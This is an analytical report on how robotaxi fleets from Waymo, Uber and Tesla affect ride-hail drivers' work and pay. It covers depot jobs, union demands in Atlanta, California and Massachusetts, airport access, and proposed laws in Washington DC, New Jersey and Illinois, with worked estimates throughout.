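Each robotaxi ride booked on Uber's app probably takes more work from Uber's drivers than one booked on Waymo's app. Only about half of Waymo's customers, at a guess, would otherwise have gone with a human driver. Someone who requests an UberX has already decided to take an Uber, so if a robotaxi comes, a driver has almost certainly lost a ride. The exceptions are people who opened the app only because they hoped for a robotaxi, or who would otherwise have booked a Waymo.

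If Uber put 100 robotaxis in San Francisco and each gave 23 rides a day, they would provide about 16,100 rides a week, or 3.3% of the Uber rides that now start in the city. If all drivers shared the loss, a driver who normally gives 31 Uber rides a week would lose about one. Uber's planned 2,000 cars would give about 322,000 rides a week worldwide, roughly the work of 5,200 full-time drivers. Uber had 9.4 million drivers and couriers in late 2025, so the effect on most of them would be tiny.

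Who owns the cars will matter more as the fleets grow. When a human driver takes a median San Francisco ride of $16.95, Uber or Lyft keeps a platform fee of about $1.64. If Uber sends its own robotaxi, it pays no driver, and the car costs nearly the same whether or not it takes the ride. Uber would therefore have a strong reason to keep its own cars busy first, as the platform in the New York simulation did until service suffered.

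Drivers may still be better off with robotaxis on Uber than with the same number on a separate app. Suppose ten people want a ride at rush hour and there are four robotaxis nearby. On Uber's app, the other six get human drivers immediately. On Waymo's app, those six see a long wait, and some will wait for a robotaxi instead of switching to Uber. This is the best argument that Uber's "hybrid" network, its term for combining human drivers and robotaxis, helps drivers as well as shareholders.

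That makes the outlook for 2028 bad for drivers in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo will be able to sell rides there without offering the overflow to Uber's drivers, and Uber will be free to bring in other robotaxis to replace the Waymo cars it might lose. Drivers could then be competing with two growing fleets instead of one small one, in addition to Tesla's in Austin.

Szumski reports that Uber is short of drivers in some countries outside the US, partly because fuel is expensive, and thinks this could force it to add robotaxis faster than it would like. A shortage should raise drivers' pay for a while, but it also gives Uber more reason to replace them.

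Uber has told investors that it wants to give drivers other kinds of work, including digital tasks for its AI business. Drivers could do these tasks during the unpaid waits between rides, which robotaxis are likely to lengthen. The extra income would depend on what the tasks pay and how many there are.

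## 2025 and 2026: new depot jobs, driver unions, airport rules and proposed laws

Uber drivers clean their own cars, check the tyres and stop for fuel or a charge, mostly without pay. When a robotaxi replaces a driver, somebody else has to do those chores, usually for a wage. GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025) quotes Leah Kaplan, a doctoral student who worked on a George Washington University study of this labour, as saying it's easy to forget "all the other pieces that the driver was providing". Kaplan expects the driver's job to split into new jobs for remote operators, customer support staff, maintenance workers and people who coordinate the response when something goes wrong.

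### Who works in the depots

Waymo leaves much of this work to other companies, such as Uber and Avomo in Austin and Lyft in Nashville. Some of the Nashville workers used to drive for Lyft, and *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026) recounts Business Insider's interviews with two of them. Chauncy Thompson inspects, charges and cleans the cars and checks their tyre pressure. He strongly prefers this to driving, partly because the hours are steady. Jonathan Baines, who drove for more than a decade, misses talking to passengers but likes the new work more. Lyft arranged the interviews, so the men's favourable accounts are unsurprising.

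*Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) gives a less cheerful account from San Francisco. In July, Reist interviewed an anonymous contractor who worked at Waymo depots around the city and had found human faeces, and worse, in the back seats. Reist's publication, Bay Area Current, is openly hostile to Waymo and accuses it of poor labour practices. One contractor and two people chosen by Lyft can't show what the typical depot job is like.

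Even a low-paid depot job can pay more than driving. The average driver keeps only about $11 an hour after the cost of the car, by the earlier estimate. A depot worker earning $18 an hour, for example, would make about $7 an hour more before tax, and would be paid for quiet periods too. But the job comes with shifts, and many part-time drivers presumably drive because they can't commit to a schedule.

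### How many jobs each car creates

Lyft and Waymo planned to open another Nashville depot in October 2026, with former ride-hail drivers as half of its workforce. The 80,000-square-foot building is Waymo's largest depot yet but needs only about 70 full-time workers, according to Landymore, so about 35 jobs would go to former drivers.

A car that gives 23 rides a day does about 104 hours of a human driver's work a week, or 2.6 full-time jobs. If half of its passengers would otherwise have gone with a human driver, it replaces 1.3. How that compares with the depot's 70 jobs depends on how many cars the depot serves:

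| Cars the depot serves | Depot jobs per car | Full-time driving jobs replaced | Driving jobs replaced per depot job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.4 | 65 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.7 | 130 | 1.9 |
| 200 | 0.35 | 260 | 3.7 |

The depot would create as many jobs as the cars replaced only if it served fewer than about 54 cars. That seems unlikely for Waymo's largest building. A parked car needs roughly 325 square feet, including space to drive in and out, so 80,000 square feet would hold well over 100 cars even if half the floor went to offices and workshops.

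Uber's estimate of the jobs lost is higher. Javi Correoso, who leads its US policy team, told the council in Washington, DC, that one robotaxi displaces roughly four drivers, according to the newsletter Ride AI. Uber was arguing for limits on Waymo at the time. His estimate matches the 104 hours if each driver works 26 hours a week and every passenger would otherwise have had a human driver. At four drivers per robotaxi, the 2,000 robotaxis planned for Uber's own app would displace about 8,000 drivers.

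Remote work probably adds few jobs beyond those at the depots. Waymo's remote staff handled roughly 162,000 cases in California in the third quarter of 2026. If each case took two minutes, that was about 5,400 hours of work, or ten full-time jobs. Even if the staff spent four-fifths of their time waiting for the next case, about 50 people could have covered the state, where Waymo gave around 300,000 rides a week. Remote staff also don't need to live in the same city as the cars.

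Waymo expects more jobs than this. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, promised to hire hundreds of local workers if Washington allowed it to operate there. In *Partnering with TechForce to support the workforce behind fully autonomous ride-hailing* (2026), the company also said it would pay for 28 scholarships for students and working technicians. The scholarships are welcome, but they are few compared with the thousands of full-time jobs' worth of driving that Waymo's rides could replace.

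### What Atlanta's drivers want

On 26 August 2026 Liza Ramsey of the Atlanta Rideshare Drivers Union presented its proposals to the city council. Ramsey asked for:

- a fee of 50 cents to $1 on every robotaxi ride, to pay for job training and grants for displaced drivers
- a ban on robotaxi pickups at Hartsfield-Jackson airport
- caps on the number of robotaxis
- more data from the companies.

Members say they have earned less, waited longer and had fewer rides since Waymo arrived in June 2025. But the union has no aggregated pay data, only anecdotes and earnings screenshots that members share in a WhatsApp group. Ramsey also acknowledged to the council that the rising cost of fuel, insurance and repairs could be part of the problem, according to Axios' *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*. That uncertainty makes the demand for data the most useful item on the list.

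The fee would raise little money. Waymo's cars had driven 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta by the end of March. At 6.7 miles per ride, as in California in the spring, that is about 800,000 rides in nine months, and probably fewer, since some of the miles were presumably driven in tests. At that pace, the fee would raise between $0.5 million and $1.1 million a year, enough for $5,000 grants to about 100 to 200 drivers.

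The fee also wouldn't come close to replacing drivers' lost income. Atlanta's riders book Waymo's cars through Uber, so nearly every robotaxi ride there probably replaces a ride with a human driver. If the driver would have grossed about $11.75, the fee would replace between 4% and 9% of that.

Waymo has offered to set up a $20 million fund for displaced drivers. If all of it went to Atlanta, it would equal what the proposed fee would raise there in two to four decades at the present number of rides. If it were spread over every Waymo city, it would equal only about 9 to 18 months of the fee at 500,000 rides a week. A single payment is worth less to drivers than a fee that grows with the number of rides, because most of the displacement is still to come.

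Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in June that the company was recruiting fewer drivers in Atlanta and Austin, in part to protect the earnings of those it had. He has also said that drivers in those cities are "making more money". Both statements could be true alongside the union's complaints. Recruiting fewer people reduces the number of drivers without anyone having to quit, so pay can hold up while the total amount of work shrinks. This hurts people who would have signed up to drive and now can't, and they aren't counted in any figures for drivers' pay.

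The policy also makes Atlanta's low platform fees harder to explain. If Uber had cut its fee there because it feared a driver shortage, it probably wouldn't have cut recruitment too.

### Unions for people without an employer

American labour law gives employees, but generally not independent contractors, the right to bargain as a group. Contractors who set prices together could face antitrust claims. States have started to make exceptions for ride-hail drivers.

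California's exception is Assembly Bill 1340, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025. It lets Uber and Lyft drivers form a union and negotiate over pay and conditions while remaining contractors. A union first has to show the state's labour board that enough active drivers support it. The law was part of a deal with the platforms, which got rules that made their insurance cheaper under SB 371.

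Driver organising in California was still at the stage of rallies in early 2026. Drivers protested against Waymo in San Francisco in January, Landymore notes. On 2 March the California Gig Workers Union joined Teamsters, firefighters and city workers outside a hearing there. They wanted Waymo's cars off the road until the city had guarantees on safety, transparency, emergency coordination and jobs, according to SEIU 1021's *Uber and Lyft drivers join freight, delivery, and San Francisco city*. We can't tell from a joint rally how many drivers have signed up, and a contract on pay is much further off.

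A union contract could fix a weakness in Proposition 22, whose pay guarantee excludes the time between rides. But it couldn't do much about Waymo, which has no drivers to bargain with. By raising pay, it could speed up the switch to robotaxis, as happens in Castro and Frazelle's model. A union that wins higher pay per ride would therefore want some say over how many driverless cars the platform uses.

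Massachusetts drivers have gone further and used their numbers against robotaxis. In the spring of 2026, the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers in the state, and other labour groups persuaded the governor's office to drop a provision from an economic development bill that would have legalised driverless ride-hailing. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises the Boston Globe's account. Mark Fagan, who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, told the Globe that unions are "a pretty substantial voting bloc". *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) reports that drivers' unions rallied in Cambridge in October and warned a transportation committee there about lost income and safety.

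This win was probably worth more to drivers than a modest raise. But it only preserves the existing arrangement, and the governor or legislature can propose the idea again in any session.

### Why the airport matters

Airport trips are long, so a driver earns more from each. They also give drivers somewhere dependable to look for the next passenger.

Suppose a driver takes someone 14 miles to the airport for $25 and brings another passenger back for $25. Driving the 28 miles costs about $19 at 67 cents a mile, so the driver keeps $31. If a robotaxi takes the return passenger and the driver goes back empty, driving still costs $19 and the driver keeps $6. This is why the Atlanta union wants to stop robotaxis from picking people up at the airport, even if they can still drop people off.

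Airports set their own conditions, so access varies a lot:

- **Phoenix.** Waymo has carried the public to and from Sky Harbor since 2022, at first from a station on the airport's train line.
- **San Francisco.** Waymo began taking some riders to and from the airport in January 2026, using the rental car centre rather than the terminals.
- **San Antonio.** Waymo picks up and drops off at the kerb outside both terminals, as well as in the ride-hail zone, according to Waymo. When the service began, it was open only to the people who could already use Waymo in the city.

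Human drivers have a slight advantage when Waymo serves an airport from an inconvenient place like the rental car centre, because a traveller with luggage has a reason to pay for a car at the terminal door. California's freeway ban also helps them a little by keeping Waymo's airport cars on ordinary streets.

San Francisco's airport has little financial reason to favour human drivers over robotaxis. It was collecting $5.50 for each ride-hail car in 2024, according to Mission Local (2024), and could charge Waymo the same. Mission Local expected resistance to come from the Teamsters and their political allies instead.

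In Atlanta, an airport ban may be the union's most realistic demand. Georgia law broadly permits driverless cars, so the city may not be able to limit them on its streets, but it owns the airport.

### The proposed laws

Arizona, Texas, Florida and Georgia let robotaxis in with few conditions. Most of the fights over drivers' jobs in 2026 took place where Waymo still needed a change in the law:

| Proposal | Who supported it | Who objected | Status |
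|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, DC: driverless taxis with a fleet cap and a mileage fee | Councilmember Charles Allen and, with reservations, Waymo | Unions, drivers and Uber | A council committee rejected it on 12 November 2026 |
| New Jersey: a three-year pilot under S1677 | Senators Andrew Zwicker and Gordon Johnson, and the state's National Federation of the Blind | Tesla | A Senate panel approved it in May, and a full vote was expected late in 2026 |
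| New Jersey: people must give 85% of a platform's rides during the pilot | Uber | Waymo objects to making any one kind of network compulsory | A proposal for the pilot |
| Massachusetts: legal driverless ride-hailing | The governor's office, at first | The App Drivers Union and other labour groups | Dropped in spring 2026 |
| Illinois: a pilot that would also study robotaxis' role in public transport | Some state legislators | Ride-hail drivers worried about their jobs | Stalled in November 2026 |

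*Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that Waymo has been mapping Chicago while it waits for Illinois to act on an autonomous vehicle bill. In October, Malevska (2026), in *Bill aims to study how self-driving vehicles can be integrated*, thought that legislators could take up the bill again. A pilot alone would probably take few rides from Chicago's drivers, but it would start the process that ends in a commercial service.

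The mayor, the taxi industry and unions have kept Waymo out of New York City, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million on lobbying in the state capital in six months, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026). Most of that money apparently had nothing to do with robotaxis, since an Uber-backed group reported spending $12.7 million on a car insurance campaign.

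### Washington's attempt at a compromise

Allen's bill came closest to allowing robotaxis in exchange for help for drivers. The spring version would have charged operators 15 cents a mile and split the money between public transport and drivers who lost work, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). The bill's text, *B26 0684 Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (Allen, 2026), describes the drivers' share as money for education and vocational training.

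A three-year permit would also have cost $6 million, against $5,500 in application fees for a human-driven service, according to the law firm Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*. A large operator could absorb that, since with 200 cars each giving 23 rides a day, the permit would cost $1.19 a ride over three years. A rival with 20 cars would pay $11.90 a ride. This difference may be why Waymo favoured high permit fees for new operators, a position that IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026) reports, citing the Financial Times.

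The July hearing lasted ten hours. Industry, business and community groups mostly supported the bill but disliked its limits and taxes. According to Holland & Knight (2026), unions and drivers opposed it, citing safety and the risk to the city's roughly 35,000 gig workers. In TheStreet's view, the machinists' union wanted a say before robotaxis arrived.

Allen then rewrote the bill. Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, lists the changes:

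- Ride-hail drivers, and contractors who maintain the robotaxis, would get the right to bargain collectively.
- Each operator could have at most 200 cars, with 800 in the whole city, and only a new law could raise the limit.
- The mileage fee would fall to 7.5 cents, and the permit would cost $750 a car plus a $15,000 application fee.
- A quarter of the money left after the city's costs would go to retraining drivers, but only for the first three years.

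The cap would have done far more for drivers than the fund. If the city reached 800 cars and each gave 23 rides a day, they would provide about 129,000 rides a week. If half of those rides replaced trips with human drivers, the lost work would equal about 1,000 full-time jobs, or a little over an hour a week for each of the 35,000 gig workers. Drivers would lose about $39 million a year in gross pay. The mileage fee on roughly 50 million miles would raise $3.8 million, of which less than $1 million would go to retraining, about 2% of the lost pay.

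The right to organise might have been worth more. According to Rogers, no other city had tied robotaxis to that right. But under the bill, letting Waymo in would also have raised Uber's and Lyft's labour costs, which gave Uber a second reason to dislike it.

Allen, the committee's chair, presented the rewritten bill on 10 November, and the committee voted it down two days later (Bash, 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). Janeese Lewis George, then the presumptive next mayor, had already called rushing the change "irresponsible" because of the jobs at risk (post reproduced in Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *JLG*). However, Rogers thought paid rides were unlikely before 2028 even if the council had passed the bill this year.

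### Uber's 85% rule

New Jersey's S1677 offers drivers little. Blackburn (2026), in *Senate panel approves bill that would create autonomous vehicle pilot program*, describes a three-year pilot run by the state's transportation department. Companies would start with a person in the car and could remove that person once the first phase passed without incident, according to Route Fifty's *Driverless cars get green light from NJ Senate panel* (2026). This addresses much of Waymo's complaint, quoted in Andrew Zwicker's *Hillsborough Lawmaker Introduces Bill to Establish Self-Driving Vehicle Pilot Program*, that an earlier version would keep it out for three years by requiring a driver throughout.

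A company would also have to drive 50,000 supervised miles in the state before it could sell driverless rides. Ten cars, each driving as much as a Waymo car does in California, would cover that distance in about a month.

Uber wanted something much stronger. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) reports that documents obtained by Wired show a draft that would require 85% of rides to have human drivers for three years. The limit would apply to each platform, so it would be far harder on Waymo than on Uber, which already has the human-driven rides it would need. At that ratio, one robotaxi giving 23 rides a day would require about 130 rides with human drivers, or 84 hours of driving. Waymo would have to recruit about a dozen drivers for each car or put its cars on another company's app.

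The same limit would hardly change anything if it applied to a whole city. In March 2026, human drivers provided between 78% and 85% of the ride-hail trips that began in San Francisco, where Waymo is strongest. New Jersey would take years to reach that level of robotaxi use. So the rule would protect drivers more by keeping out companies that have no drivers than by limiting robotaxi rides. It would guarantee drivers a share of each platform's rides, but not a number of rides or a rate of pay.

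Uber presents its robotaxi policy as a matter of fairness to workers. Its white paper, *Unlocking the Promise of Autonomy* (2026), sets out a "responsible transition" that includes them, and Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026) notes that the company now openly acknowledges the risk to jobs. By September, Uber, which had helped pay for the Proposition 22 campaign, was working with unions to slow the rollout, according to *Ubers helomvändning* (Stenlund, 2026), which summarises a Financial Times report.

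Few observers believe this concern is Uber's real motive. Sellers (2026), in *Uber tries to slow driverless cars by siding with union*, thinks Uber is really worried about Waymo, and Axios' *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze* (2026) likewise describes a company trying to stop Waymo from getting too far ahead. They're probably right, but drivers can benefit from a rule whatever Uber's motive is. The danger for drivers is that Uber shares their interest only for now. Once it has enough robotaxis of its own to provide more than 15% of its rides, Uber will have the same reason as Waymo to want the limit removed.

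### Safer rides, and cheaper ones

The best argument against all these limits is that they make people less safe. Waymo told New Jersey legislators that its cars had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance, according to New Jersey 101.5. Ride AI reports on a newer Waymo comparison with people driving in the same places at the same times. Waymo estimates that its cars avoided 359 injury crashes over 127 million miles, or about 2.8 per million miles.

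At that rate, 800 robotaxis in Washington would have about 140 fewer such crashes a year than people driving the same 50 million miles. The actual reduction would be smaller because some of the rides would be new, and nobody would otherwise have driven those miles. Waymo also compares its cars with drivers in general, and people who drive for a living may be safer than average. Still, even 70 more crashes a year is a lot to accept to save about 1,000 full-time jobs, and the drivers' campaigns seldom mention this tradeoff.

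Blind riders have a particular interest in robotaxis, so their federation supports the New Jersey pilot. Wheelchair users have less to gain so far. Waymo's policy lead admitted at the Washington hearing that the company hadn't found a wheelchair-accessible vehicle that works with its sensors. Correoso also pointed out that a robotaxi can't help an older passenger to the door.

The claim that limits deny people a cheaper ride is weaker, since Waymo cost more than Uber and Lyft in early 2026. It is stronger against New Jersey's proposed requirement for cameras and two other kinds of sensor, which would exclude Tesla's camera-only cars. Tesla charged less than half as much as Uber in the Bay Area. Tesla complains in *Contact Members of the New Jersey Legislature to Oppose S. 1677* that the bill would keep its service from older and disabled people. Zwicker says the rule is about safety, but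 it would also protect New Jersey's drivers from the competitor most likely to undercut them.

Caps can also make the service worse for the people who do get it. The Innovation Majority Institute argues that with fewer cars spread over a whole city, each has to drive farther to reach a passenger, and neighbourhoods at the edge wait longest. The Institute for Progress' *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act* recommended a cap of at least 600 cars, simpler help for displaced drivers and the same mileage tax on human-driven rides. Taxing both would be fair as a charge for using the roads, but it would make drivers help pay for the fund meant to compensate them.

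A fee on robotaxis alone keeps most of the safety benefit and still raises money for the people who lose work, but the fees proposed so far are too small to make up for their lost income. To replace the $39 million that Washington's drivers stood to lose, the city would have had to collect nearly $6 on each robotaxi ride and give all of it to them. Many passengers would go back to Uber at that price.
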